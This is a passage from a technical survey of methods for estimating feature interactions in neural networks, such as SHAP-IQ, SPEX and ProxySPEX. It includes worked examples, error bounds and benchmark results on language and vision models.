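where the sum leaves out the empty and full masks. KernelSHAP, a popular estimator of Shapley values, solves this problem on a sample of masks. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, extended it to Shapley interactions. Their algorithm fits the single-variable scores first, subtracts the resulting predictions from the outputs, and fits the pairwise scores to what is left. It then repeats the process for triples and larger sets.

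In the double-negative example, all three Shapley values are 1, so the first prediction is simply the number of words present. The second step subtracts half of a pair's score from the prediction when exactly one of the pair's words is present, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. "Never" and "fails" have a score of 4, so the prediction for "never" alone falls from 1 to the correct value of −1, while the prediction for both words stays at 2, which is also correct.

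Regression can separate the effects of variables that happen to occur together in the sample. If a network only adds up single-word effects, the first fit is exact once there are enough different masks, but SHAP-IQ's averages would still contain random error.

Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the exact regression gives the Shapley interactions for single variables and pairs. They conjecture the same for larger sets, and numerical checks support this. They also tested a simpler version that fits all orders at once. This version is often more accurate with few masks, but its interaction estimates do not converge to the exact ones. In the step-by-step version, errors in the early fits carry over into the higher orders.

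The regression also needs more masks and memory as k grows. With 100 words, pairs give 4,950 unknowns, so a unique solution requires at least that many masks. Triples give 161,700 unknowns, and the matrix to be solved would take about 209 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

### Comparisons from 2023 to 2026

The first tests used inputs small enough to compute every score exactly. In 2023, *SHAP-IQ* tested its method on film reviews of 14 tokens and photographs divided into 14 regions, using up to 16,384 model calls. The method had lower error than permutation sampling for both the Shapley interaction and the Shapley-Taylor index. For Faith-Shap, an existing regression method was more accurate on the reviews, but SHAP-IQ was more accurate on artificial functions of 30 variables.

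In 2024, SVARM-IQ improved on SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling in tests with 14 to 16 variables. On one photograph divided into 16 patches, its scores from 5,000 model calls looked almost identical to the exact scores, which take 65,536 calls. Later that year, KernelSHAP-IQ had the lowest error on house-price data with 8 variables and bicycle-rental data with 12. On film reviews, it was about as accurate as SVARM-IQ for pairs and more accurate for triples.

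These results are now mainly of historical interest. Fourteen variables form only 91 pairs and 364 triples, and 16,384 calls are enough to run all their masks. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, testing all four estimators against its own method on 54 datasets with up to 1,776 variables. That method first fits a stand-in model that needs little compute to the masked outputs. It had lower squared error than the four estimators, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ had previously been the best estimator at large budgets, but it became infeasible for some of the larger problems.

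### How the cost grows with order

The number of sets of size k grows about as n^k, and SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ update a number for each set after every model call. The random error grows too. Thies and colleagues analysed the estimator behind SHAP-IQ, with mask sizes drawn uniformly as in the worked example. If M is the largest absolute output and m is the number of masks, the variance of a Shapley interaction estimate is at most

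- c · M² · log(n)/m for single variables,
- c · M² · n^(k−1)/m for sets of k ≥ 2 variables,

where c depends only on k. Doubling the number of variables therefore doubles the masks needed for pairs, quadruples them for triples and multiplies them by 16 for sets of five.

Their proof also contains an exact formula for the worst-case variance. The table applies it to 100 variables with M = 1 and a target standard error of 0.1.

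| Order | Sets to score | Masks needed | Score updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 1,050 | about 105,000 |
| 2 | 4,950 | about 22,300 | about 110 million |
| 3 | 161,700 | about 577,000 | about 93 billion |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | about 270 million | about 2 × 10^16 |

At 1,000 masked inputs per second, the model calls take 22 seconds for pairs, 10 minutes for triples and three days for sets of five. For sets of five, the updates would take even longer, more than seven months at a billion updates per second.

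The error depends on the size of the outputs, so a network with large outputs and weak interactions is hard to analyse this way. The worst case is a function that outputs 1 on every mask, although all its interactions are zero. Subtracting v(∅) solves that case, but a function that outputs 0 on the fully masked input and 1 everywhere else is almost as bad. Subtracting a stand-in model's predictions first can help by making the remaining outputs smaller.

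For triples, sampling may need more calls than the 166,751 that give every AND interaction up to order three exactly. But the Shapley interaction averages over contexts of every size, not just text that is almost completely masked.

Estimating the Banzhaf index takes far fewer masks. If every mask is equally likely, the formula from Thies and colleagues gives a variance of at most 4^k · M²/m, regardless of n. The same standard error then takes 1,600 masks for pairs, 6,400 for triples and about 102,000 for sets of five. But about 96% of these masks keep between 40 and 60 of the 100 words, so the index describes half-masked text. An AND effect of size 1 on ten words adds only 1/256 to the Banzhaf score of each pair of those words, but 1/9 to the pair's Shapley interaction. Scoring all 75 million sets of five also remains slow, unless coded masks make it possible to search for the large coefficients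 without listing every set.

### Error bars without sparsity

SHAP-IQ provides unbiased estimates for any value function, including one with thousands of interactions of similar size. The probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(m · ε²), where σ² is the variance of a single contribution. SHAP-IQ can estimate σ² from the same sample, which gives an error bar for every score. An analyst can also estimate scores for only a few sets of interest, such as the pairs that contain a negation, whereas regression has to fit all the scores together.

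Error bars need careful interpretation when there are thousands of scores. Suppose the 4,950 pairwise and 161,700 three-way interactions among 100 words are all zero, and the errors follow a normal distribution. About 13 pairs and 440 triples would still have estimates more than three standard errors from zero, and these false discoveries would be at the top of any ranking by strength. One safeguard is to use some of the masks to select the strongest candidates, then estimate only those again with new masks.

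## Using coded masks to find a sparse set of interactions

Sampling methods score every set of inputs up to a fixed order, even though most sets have no effect if the network's interactions are sparse. Coded masks can instead combine the interactions into a few hundred sums, which are then decoded to find the sets that contributed to each. Kang and colleagues did this for AND interactions in *Learning to Understand*, using the Sparse Möbius Transform. A year later, SPEX applied the same idea to Fourier coefficients.

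### Adding interactions together in bins

The Sparse Möbius Transform first chooses b groups of variables, which may overlap. It runs the network once for each of the 2^b ways to mask whole groups, leaving all other variables in place. It then applies the fast AND transform to the 2^b outputs, as if each group were a single variable.

Masking any group that contains one of an interaction's variables removes the interaction, so it behaves like an AND of the groups that contain its variables. For each combination of groups, the transform returns the sum of all interactions that involve exactly those groups. We can think of each combination as a bin that holds those interactions.

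If each group is a single word, this is the fixed-context analysis described earlier. The mixing with unmasked words was a drawback there, but it is useful here because it lets even a few masks carry information about every interaction in the input.

A bin may be empty, hold one interaction or hold several. To find out which, the algorithm repeats the set of masks with one extra variable masked every time. If a bin holds a single interaction, its sum drops to zero when the extra variable is part of that interaction and otherwise stays the same. Repeating this for every variable reveals the interaction's members. If the sum changes to any other value, the bin holds several interactions.

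The algorithm resolves bins that contain several interactions by using different groupings, because an interaction that shares a bin under one grouping may be alone under another. Once the algorithm identifies an interaction that is alone, it subtracts it from the other bins that contain that interaction, which may leave another interaction alone. Coding theorists call this process peeling.

### A case with three interactions

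The six-word sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" might have only three non-zero interactions: −2 for "fails", +1 for "impress" and +4 for "never" and "fails" together. The algorithm starts without this information.

The algorithm first tries every combination of masking "acting" and "fails" while keeping the other four words. The output is 1 with both masked, 1 with only "acting" restored, 3 with only "fails" restored and 3 with both restored. The transform then gives the sum of the interactions in each of four bins. The sum is 1 for interactions that involve neither word, 2 for those that involve "fails" but not "acting", and 0 for the other two bins. The algorithm then does the same with "never" and "to". The table shows the non-zero bins and how they change when one more word is masked throughout.

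| Extra word masked | Neither "acting" nor "fails" | "Fails" only | Neither "never" nor "to" | "Never" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| her | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| acting | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| never | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| to | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| impress | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The first bin drops to zero only when "impress" is masked, so it holds the interaction of "impress" alone, with a value of +1. The last bin drops to zero when either "never" or "fails" is masked, so it holds the interaction between those two words, with a value of +4. The other two bins change to nonzero values, so each holds more than one interaction.

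The algorithm then subtracts the pair's contribution from the "fails" bin, which lowers the sum from 2 to −2. The pair was inactive when "never" was masked, so that entry stays at −2. Every entry in the corrected column is −2 except the one in the row for "fails", which is 0. The remaining interaction is therefore "fails" alone, with a value of −2, and the algorithm has found all three interactions.

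The procedure uses two groupings, with four masks per grouping and seven versions of each mask, which gives 56 outputs. Many of these masks are duplicates, so only 29 of the 64 possible masks are used. The reduction is small for six words, but it grows quickly with longer inputs because the number of masks rises in proportion to n rather than doubling with each added word.

### Group testing

Varying single words works badly when interactions involve few words and the text is long. If the algorithm varies eight of 100 words, a random three-word interaction includes none of them 78% of the time, so most interactions land in the same bin.

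Larger groups spread the interactions across more bins. A group of about 21 words contains at least one word from roughly half of all three-word interactions, so eight such groups distribute them over most of the 256 bins.

This is a form of group testing, which Robert Dorfman described in 1943 as a way to screen soldiers for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood samples from many soldiers and tests the mixture instead of testing each sample. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. In a bin with one interaction, the variables of that interaction correspond to the infected soldiers. Masking a group of variables is a pooled test, which is positive if the bin's sum drops to zero.

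Group testing also shortens the identification step. For six words and an interaction known to involve only one of them, three tests are enough:

- mask "her", "acting", "never" and "fails",
- mask "her", "acting", "to" and "impress",
- mask "her", "never" and "to".

Each word gives a different pattern of results. For example, if only the second test removes the interaction, the word must be "impress". With 100 words, seven tests instead of 100 could identify a single word. For interactions of up to t of the n variables, the number of tests grows in proportion to t·log n. The tests do not depend on each other's results, so the network can process all the masks in parallel.

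### What the theorems guarantee

Kang and colleagues proved two results for functions with K non-zero interactions. In the table, O(Kn) means at most a constant times Kn for large n.

| | Interactions of any order | At most t variables each |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed location | Uniformly random among all 2^n sets | Uniformly random among sets of up to t variables |
| Limits on growth | K at most about 2^(n/3) | K polynomial in n, t at most about n^0.409 |
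| Model calls | O(Kn) | O(Kt log n) |
| Computing time | O(Kn²) | K times a polynomial in n |

In both cases, the probability of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The results are asymptotic, so they don't determine how many calls a particular input needs.

In their 2026 study of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues give the algorithm's complexity as O(nK log n), which matches neither theorem. It is higher than both theorems' counts of model calls but lower than the O(Kn²) computing time that the original paper proves.

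The random-location assumption matters more than the exact formula. Nearly all subsets of a 100-word input contain between 30 and 70 words, so the result for interactions of any order applies to a network whose typical interaction involves about 50 words. The low-order version is more realistic, but interactions in trained networks aren't randomly located either. In the double-negative example, the pair contains both of the single-word sets, "never" and "fails". Kang and colleagues acknowledge that strong pairs are likely to reappear within strong triples, and suggest that a more specialised algorithm could use this.

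In simulations that met the assumptions, the algorithm perfectly recovered a function with 1,000 variables and 100 interactions from roughly 100,000 of the 10^301 possible masks. For functions with ten interactions of order five, it was the only method tested that remained feasible beyond 100 variables.

In the tests on real models described earlier, which included film reviews of up to 38 words, the algorithm found the sets, and an additional regression on random masks estimated the size of their effects. The high R² in those tests therefore shows that the algorithm found useful sets, but not that its own estimates of their effects were accurate.

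### Why noise grows with AND interactions

Real networks also have many small interactions outside the main list. These act like noise in the bin sums, so sums that should be zero are not. The second theorem allows for noise, but it assumes that the noise is added directly to the bin sums and that its size stays fixed. If the errors are in the network's outputs, the transform enlarges them before they reach the bins.

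Errors grow here in the same way as they do for high-order AND interactions. With eight groups, a typical bin combines 16 outputs, so an error of typical size σ in each output becomes about 4σ. For the bin that touches all eight groups, it becomes 16σ. Using more groups to separate more interactions makes these errors larger.

The Fourier transform behaves differently because it preserves total squared size:

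Σ over sets T of F(T)² = (1/2^n) · Σ over masks S of v(S)².

In the double-negative example, both sides equal 2. The identity also applies to errors, so the squared errors of all Fourier coefficients add up to the average squared error of the outputs, however many variables there are. With AND interactions, independent output errors of variance σ² produce an average variance of (3/2)^n · σ² per interaction, or about 3,300σ² for 20 variables.

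This comparison slightly overstates the Fourier transform's advantage, because the transform also shrinks the signal. An AND effect of size 1 on three words becomes eight Fourier coefficients of size 1/8. With 256 masks, the error in each Fourier bin is σ/16, so the signal is 2/σ times the noise. In a typical AND bin, the signal is only 1/(4σ) times the noise, eight times worse. The Fourier transform's advantage halves with each additional word and disappears at order six. It is the better choice for noisy functions of low order, but not necessarily for a few large effects of high order.

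### SPEX sorts Fourier coefficients by parity

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) also starts with b groups, but each group is a random half of the variables. For every combination of groups, it keeps the variables that belong to an odd number of the selected groups and masks the rest. A Fourier transform of the 2^b outputs then gives the bin sums. Two coefficients share a bin if, for every group, their sets both contain an even number of the group's variables or both contain an odd number.

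This rule separates nested sets much better. With eight groups of about 21 words each, the Sparse Möbius Transform would put "fails" and the pair ("never", "fails") in the same bin about 24% of the time, because only a group that contains "never" but not "fails" can separate them. In SPEX, any group that contains "never" separates them, so they share a bin with probability 1/256. Any two different sets share a bin with this same probability. Because the masks are random, SPEX avoids most collisions even if the network's interactions are not in random places.

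SPEX uses shifts to identify the contents of a bin. A shift switches certain variables in every mask from kept to masked, or from masked to kept. This changes the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the shifted variables, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

In the double-negative example from the first section, suppose the two groups are "never" alone and "fails" alone, and "impress" is masked. The four outputs are 0, −1, −1 and 2. The bin with an odd overlap with both groups has the sum (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1, which is the coefficient of the pair. Shifting either "never" or "fails" changes the sum to −1, while shifting "impress" leaves it at 1. The signs therefore identify the pair as "never" and "fails".

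### Decoding with an error-correcting code

With one shift per variable, a 100-word input would require 100 shifts. SPEX needs only 40 because it takes them from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code widely used in digital communication. A BCH code adds check bits to a message so that a receiver can find and correct up to t wrong bits.

SPEX represents the unknown set as a string of n bits, with a 1 for each variable in the set, and treats it as a message that was received as all zeros. Each 1 then counts as a transmission error. The signs from the shifts supply the check bits, and a standard decoding algorithm finds the errors and therefore the variables in the set.

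Noise can also reverse some of the signs. Decoding is guaranteed to work if the number of variables in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues use t = 5 in *SPEX* because most important sets have fewer than five members. The guarantee then covers a set of three with up to two wrong signs, but a set of five only if every sign is correct. SPEX also retries the decoding with different values for the least certain signs to improve the odds of success.

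SPEX repeats this process with three independent choices of groups. When it decodes a set, it checks that the set belongs in the bin where it was found and that the observed pattern closely matches the expected one. It estimates the set's coefficient by correcting the signs and averaging over the shifts. It then subtracts this estimate from the matching bins in all three groupings and tries to decode those bins again. This is peeling with estimated values, which engineers describe as message passing between bins and coefficients.

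### Converting the coefficients into other scores

The result is a short list of Fourier coefficients, from which SPEX can compute other scores without further model calls. For example,

Shapley value of i = −2 · Σ over sets S that contain i and have odd size of F(S)/|S|.

In the double-negative example, the only non-zero coefficient of odd size that involves "never" is its own, −0.5. Its Shapley value is therefore 1, as before. The formula for a Shapley interaction is similar:

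(−2)^|S| · Σ over sets R that contain S, with |R| − |S| even, of F(R)/(|R| − |S| + 1).

For "never" and "fails", this gives 4 · 1 = 4.

Conversion to AND interactions needs more care because coefficients that predict masked outputs well can still give inaccurate AND interactions. Suppose a network has a single AND effect of size 1 on three words. The coefficient for all three is −1/8 and that for each pair is +1/8, so they cancel when we calculate a pair's AND interaction. If SPEX misses one pair's coefficient, the calculation gives that pair an AND interaction of 4 · (−1/8) = −0.5, although the network has no such interaction. For a set S, the conversion also multiplies errors in the coefficients by 2^|S|, which is 32 for a set of five words.

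### How many model calls SPEX needs

With C groupings, 2^b masks in each and about t·log₂ n shifts, the number of model calls is approximately

C · 2^b · t · log₂ n.

The standard settings are C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. They require about 25,500 calls for 100 variables and 38,300 for 1,000, a 1.5-fold increase for ten times as many variables.

The actual numbers are somewhat higher, at 31,488 for 100 variables and 43,008 for 1,000. BCH codes come only in certain lengths, so 100 variables need the same code as 215, which has 40 shifts. The unshifted masks add one more version, for a total of 3 · 256 · 41 = 31,488.

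For small inputs, running every mask takes fewer calls than SPEX. SPEX's budget for 12 to 36 variables is 21,504 calls, but 14 variables have only 16,384 possible masks.

### Tests on film reviews and question answering

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets:

- Sentiment has 160 film reviews of 8 to about 2,000 words. The model was DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned for sentiment, and each word was a variable.
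- HotpotQA has questions whose answers combine information from several Wikipedia articles. Each sentence was a variable.
- DROP has questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. Each word was a variable.

The experiments on HotpotQA and DROP used 100 examples from each dataset and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights. Faithfulness was measured as the R² on 10,000 random masks per input. The table compares SPEX with the best single-variable method, either the Banzhaf value or LIME (which fits a sparse linear model), and with the best interaction index that could be computed. That index was always Faith-Banzhaf, which is like Faith-Shap but weights all masks equally.

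| Dataset and length | SPEX | Best single-variable method | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| Sentiment, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | not feasible |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | not feasible |
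| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

SPEX beats the single-variable methods at every length, but Faith-Banzhaf is slightly better than SPEX on HotpotQA with 16 to 63 sentences. SPEX's main advantage is that it still works on longer inputs. On film reviews, the run time of the other interaction methods rose steeply with length, while that of SPEX hardly changed. On DROP and HotpotQA, the Shapley-Taylor index did not finish within 30 minutes.

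An R² of about 0.5 to 0.7 leaves much of the output unexplained. SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients in the shortest reviews but only 82 in the longest, which is fewer than one per ten words. Long reviews probably have at least as many interactions as short ones, but with smaller coefficients, many of them too weak for SPEX to detect.

In the removal test, each method chose which variables to mask to change the output most. On film reviews, SPEX performed about as well as second-order indices. On DROP and HotpotQA inputs with 32 to 63 variables, it outperformed all the other methods, and on longer inputs it outperformed the single-variable methods. This is useful evidence because the masks in this test can be very different from the random half-masked inputs used to measure R².

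HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. The researchers calculated the share of labelled sentences in each of the ten strongest interactions. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every budget. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction consisted of the three labelled sentences. However, a single labelled sentence gets the same full score as a correct group of three, so the measure does not test whether a method finds the right combinations. A model may also use different sentences from the ones a person needs.

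### A check with synonyms

In a modified version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI, still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time.

Shapley values pointed to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

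This test uses ordinary text, so it avoids the objection that masked inputs are unnatural. The result suggests that the model was reacting to a familiar combination of words from the original problem. But the test covers only one prompt, and a stronger test would also replace four other words to see whether any change of that size has the same effect.

### Dense functions and small budgets

SPEX depends on most large coefficients being alone in a bin at some point. The next table gives the probability that a given coefficient starts out alone in one grouping, assuming all coefficients are about equally large and fall into bins at random.

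| b | Bins per grouping | Model calls at n = 100 | Alone, with 100 coefficients | Alone, with 1,000 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,968 | 0.2% | almost never |
| 6 | 64 | 7,872 | 21% | almost never |
| 8 | 256 | 31,488 | 68% | 2% |

With b = 8 and 100 coefficients, most are alone in their bins from the start, and peeling can find many of the rest, but with 1,000 coefficients, few are alone and peeling has little to start from. Unequal sizes help, because a large coefficient can still be decoded if the others in its bin are small.

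A function can be sparse in AND interactions but not in Fourier coefficients. For example, a single AND effect on ten words has 1,024 small Fourier coefficients. SPEX would probably miss this effect entirely, because each bin holds four of the coefficients on average, and 386 of the 1,024 involve more than five words.

Results for SPEX at small budgets are mixed. Kang and colleagues report that it often predicted masked outputs better than linear and second-order models, even with b = 4. But in *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues compared methods for finding the most influential variables, and SPEX had too few masks to beat LASSO, a linear regression that favours short lists of variables, except on film reviews. Their own method needs about a tenth as many masks as SPEX for similar performance.

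SPEX also fixes all its masks in advance. This allows parallel processing, but an input with three interactions uses as many masks as one with 300. Increasing b by one doubles the number of masks, so SPEX cannot add just a few more where the first results are unclear.

An ordinary regression may be simpler for inputs of moderate size. Kang and colleagues note that if n and the maximum order are small enough, one can list all the possible sets and fit their Fourier coefficients directly with LASSO.

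### Choosing masks as the results come in

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) returns to AND interactions and uses earlier outputs to choose later masks. The algorithm starts with the intact input, whose output is the sum of all interactions. It then masks a group of variables, which splits the interactions into two branches. The new output is the sum of the interactions that include none of the masked variables, and the difference between the two outputs is the sum of the rest. The algorithm discards a branch if its sum is zero. Otherwise, it keeps splitting the branch until only one set of variables is possible, and it subtracts each interaction it finds from later outputs.

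For K interactions of at most t variables each, the fully adaptive version needs O(Kt log(n/t)) model calls. A second version needs O(Kt² log n) calls but can process many masks at once, in a number of rounds that does not depend on K. Neither version assumes that the interactions have random locations, so both can handle nested sets.

Erginbas and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better. Each interaction could involve any of at least (n/t)^t sets of inputs, and each output gives limited information about which interactions are present. For 100 interactions of up to three words in a 100-word text, with whole-number effects from 1 to 100, this means any algorithm needs at least 107 calls. The upper bound for the adaptive algorithm is a constant times about 1,500, compared with 31,488 calls for SPEX. However, the adaptive algorithm needs exact outputs, while SPEX tolerates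 noise.

Choosing masks carefully is especially important for AND interactions because nested sets are hard to tell apart with random masks. A mask can distinguish an effect of nine words from an effect of the same nine plus a tenth only if it keeps the nine and hides the tenth. If each word is kept half the time, only one random mask in 1,024 does this. Keeping more words makes such masks more common, but then the two effects are active on almost the same masks, which makes them hard to separate by standard regression methods. With Fourier coefficients, the parity functions for the same two sets differ on half of all masks.

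The adaptive algorithms have their own weakness: positive and negative interactions can cancel. The double-negative example shows how serious this can be. Its interactions are −1 for "never", −1 for "fails", +1 for "impress" and +4 for the pair. Suppose the algorithm tests the words in order:

1. The intact input gives 3.
2. Masking "never" gives 0, because "fails" and "impress" cancel. The algorithm discards everything that does not involve "never".
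3. Masking "fails" instead also gives 0, because "never" and "impress" cancel. The algorithm discards "never" alone.
4. Masking "impress" gives 2. The algorithm assigns +2 to the pair and the remaining +1 to all three words.

It uses only four model calls, but it misses all three single-word effects, gives the pair half its true value and reports a three-word interaction that doesn't exist. Its description predicts the wrong output for each word on its own.

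Erginbas and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the interactions in a branch never add up to exactly zero. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real network, but with noisy outputs the algorithm would have to treat small sums as zero, and then near-cancellation would cause the same errors. This is a practical concern because the measurements in earlier sections showed a lot of cancellation in trained networks. The tests of the adaptive algorithms had no noise, and they used digital circuits and metabolic networks in which every effect was +1, so nothing could cancel. Until someone shows that the algorithms can be made to tolerate noise, their low call counts do not carry over to neural networks.

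## Fitting a cheap stand-in model and reading its interactions

An analyst can also find a sparse set of interactions using ordinary random masks instead of coded ones. The analyst fits a proxy model that takes little compute to run and predicts the network's output from the mask, then computes the proxy's interactions without calling the network again. ProxySPEX, the method of Butler and colleagues, uses decision trees as the proxy. It relies on a third regularity in networks' interactions, besides sparsity and low order.

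### Large interactions come with large subsets

Butler and colleagues call this regularity "hierarchy". When a set has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets tend to have large coefficients too. To measure this, they list the sets with the k largest coefficients. For each set on the list, they calculate the fraction of its members whose individual removal leaves another set on the list. The direct subset rate is the average of these fractions, with the empty set counted as 1.

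Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty set counts as 1. Removing the only member of {1} or {2} leaves the empty set, which is on the list, so each of these also scores 1. Removing 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which is not. This set therefore scores 1/2. The direct subset rate is the average, (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

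Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until its coefficients predicted masked outputs with an R² above 0.9, then measured the rate. It was above 80% for every list length they tried. In nearly all cases, they could also build up a listed set one variable at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. SPEX does not assume hierarchy when it decodes a coefficient, so the method did not guarantee this result.

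Much of the hierarchy among Fourier coefficients probably follows from arithmetic. A single AND effect spreads equally over the Fourier coefficients of all its subsets, so its direct subset rate is 1, even though none of the smaller sets has an AND effect. The same is true of an OR effect. Any network with only a few AND and OR effects, all low-order, will tend to have hierarchical Fourier coefficients, so the evidence for sparse AND and OR interactions also supports the hierarchy assumption.

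### Why boosted trees need few samples

A decision tree predicts the output by testing one variable at a time, such as whether the mask keeps "never". At each step, the fitting algorithm chooses the test that most reduces the squared error, then repeats this within each branch. Gradient boosting sums many such trees and fits each new one to the errors left by the previous ones.

This procedure suits hierarchical functions because each answer makes the next question easier to find. For example, an output might be 1 when a mask keeps three particular words and 0 otherwise. Over random masks, the average output is 1/4 with the first word and 0 without it. Among masks that keep the first word, adding the second raises the average from 0 to 1/2, and among masks that keep both, adding the third raises it from 0 to 1. With 100 variables, the algorithm compares at most 100 questions at each step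 and doesn't have to search all the triples.

The algorithm has no such guidance in choosing questions for a parity function on three variables, because the average output stays at zero until all three are known. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees did far better than linear regression, random forests and small neural networks on a hierarchical function, but badly on a sum of ten separate parity functions of five variables each. High-order AND effects are also hard to find. An AND effect on ten words is active on about three of 3,000 random masks, and the first question about one of those words changes the average output by only 1/512.

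### From masks to a short list of coefficients

ProxySPEX first runs the network on random masks that keep each variable with probability one half. It then fits boosted trees to the outputs. It chooses settings such as the number and depth of the trees by cross-validation, which tests each setting on masks left out of the fit.

The next step is to compute the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, starting at the leaves. A leaf is a constant, so only its empty-set coefficient is non-zero. At a split on variable i, let A be a set's coefficient in the branch where i is masked and B its coefficient in the branch where i is kept. The set's combined coefficient is (A + B)/2, and the coefficient of the set with i added is (A − B)/2.

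In the double-negative example from the first section, all three words are equally good first questions, so suppose the tree starts with "never". If the tree may have only three leaves, its next question is about "fails", in the branch that keeps "never". Averaging the outputs in each leaf gives values of 0 if "never" is masked, −0.5 if "never" is kept and "fails" is masked, and 2.5 if both are kept.

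Combining the last two leaves gives 1 for the empty set and (−0.5 − 2.5)/2 = −1.5 for "fails". Combining these with the first leaf gives

| Set of words | Tree's coefficient | Exact coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| never | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| fails | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| impress | 0 | −0.5 |
| never, fails | 0.75 | 1 |

The first tree finds the pair and explains 79% of the variance in the outputs. The second tree fits what the first leaves unexplained, and its best first split is on "impress".

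Finally, ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients. On film reviews and captioned images, about 200 predicted masked outputs as well as the complete list did. An optional regression then re-estimates the kept coefficients from the original outputs, and the algorithm uses the new values if they lower the cross-validation error. In the example, a regression on the tree's four sets over all eight masks would correct the pair to 1 and "fails" to −0.5. It could not add "impress", because that set is not one of the four.

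### How much ProxySPEX saves

Butler and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of input:

| Input | Examples | Variables | Explained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256 to 512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA questions | 50 | 64 to 128 sentences | Llama 3 |
| DROP questions | 50 | 256 to 512 words | Llama 3 |
| Images with captions (MS-COCO) | 50 | 60 to 85 patches and words | CLIP |

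The CLIP model scores how well a text matches an image. Each input with n variables received α·n·log₂(n) masks, with α set to 2, 4, 6 or 8. For 100 variables, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks. The formula is a heuristic from sparse recovery theory and assumes that the number of important interactions grows in proportion to n.

On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, the sparse linear regression. Fitting on more masks widened the gap, because a model without interactions soon stops improving. On the film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. When the methods were used to choose which variables to mask to change the output most, ProxySPEX's choices changed it over 20% more than LASSO's.

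The tenfold saving may not hold for longer inputs. At 1,000 variables, the formula gives about 20,000 masks for α = 2 and 80,000 for α = 8, while SPEX uses 43,008 with its standard settings. SPEX may need more than that at this length if longer inputs have more interactions to separate.

ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five times as fast for the larger CLIP model. These speed-ups are smaller than the reduction in calls, mostly because ProxySPEX also has to fit the trees. If SPEX makes ten times as many calls and its decoding time is negligible, fitting and extraction take about 70% of ProxySPEX's time for DistilBERT and half for CLIP. The speed-up should get closer to tenfold for networks that are slower to run.

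### Attention heads and training images

The variables can also be parts of the model itself. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to study attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between tokens. They took groups of three layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave 96 heads per group, and masked a head by setting its output to zero. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history, so each evaluation required running the model on all 120.

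One evaluation took about 1.7 seconds on an H100 GPU, and the 5,000 evaluations for one group took about two and a half hours. SPEX's standard number of evaluations would have taken about 15 hours. The researchers then used the fitted function to decide which heads to remove. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen by LASSO or by picking the best of 5,000 random selections. With 111 questions, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points at 60% accuracy, so only large differences are reliable.

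The coefficients also showed that heads in the first three layers contributed largely independently. Interactions were more important in later layers, and Butler and colleagues report in their 2026 article that most of them were between heads in the same layer.

Modelling interactions is not always worth the extra evaluations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five heads most important for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. Its method estimates only single-head effects, and with 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads it did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations over 96 heads. The comparison is a weak test of ProxySPEX, which had only a tenth of its original budget. But the result is plausible, because a few heads with large separate effects are easy to find without modelling interactions.

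Measuring how training images jointly affect one prediction takes far more computation, because each "model call" requires training a new network on a subset of the images. Butler and colleagues reused 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training images. That number of networks corresponds to α = 0.38, well below the values in the text experiments.

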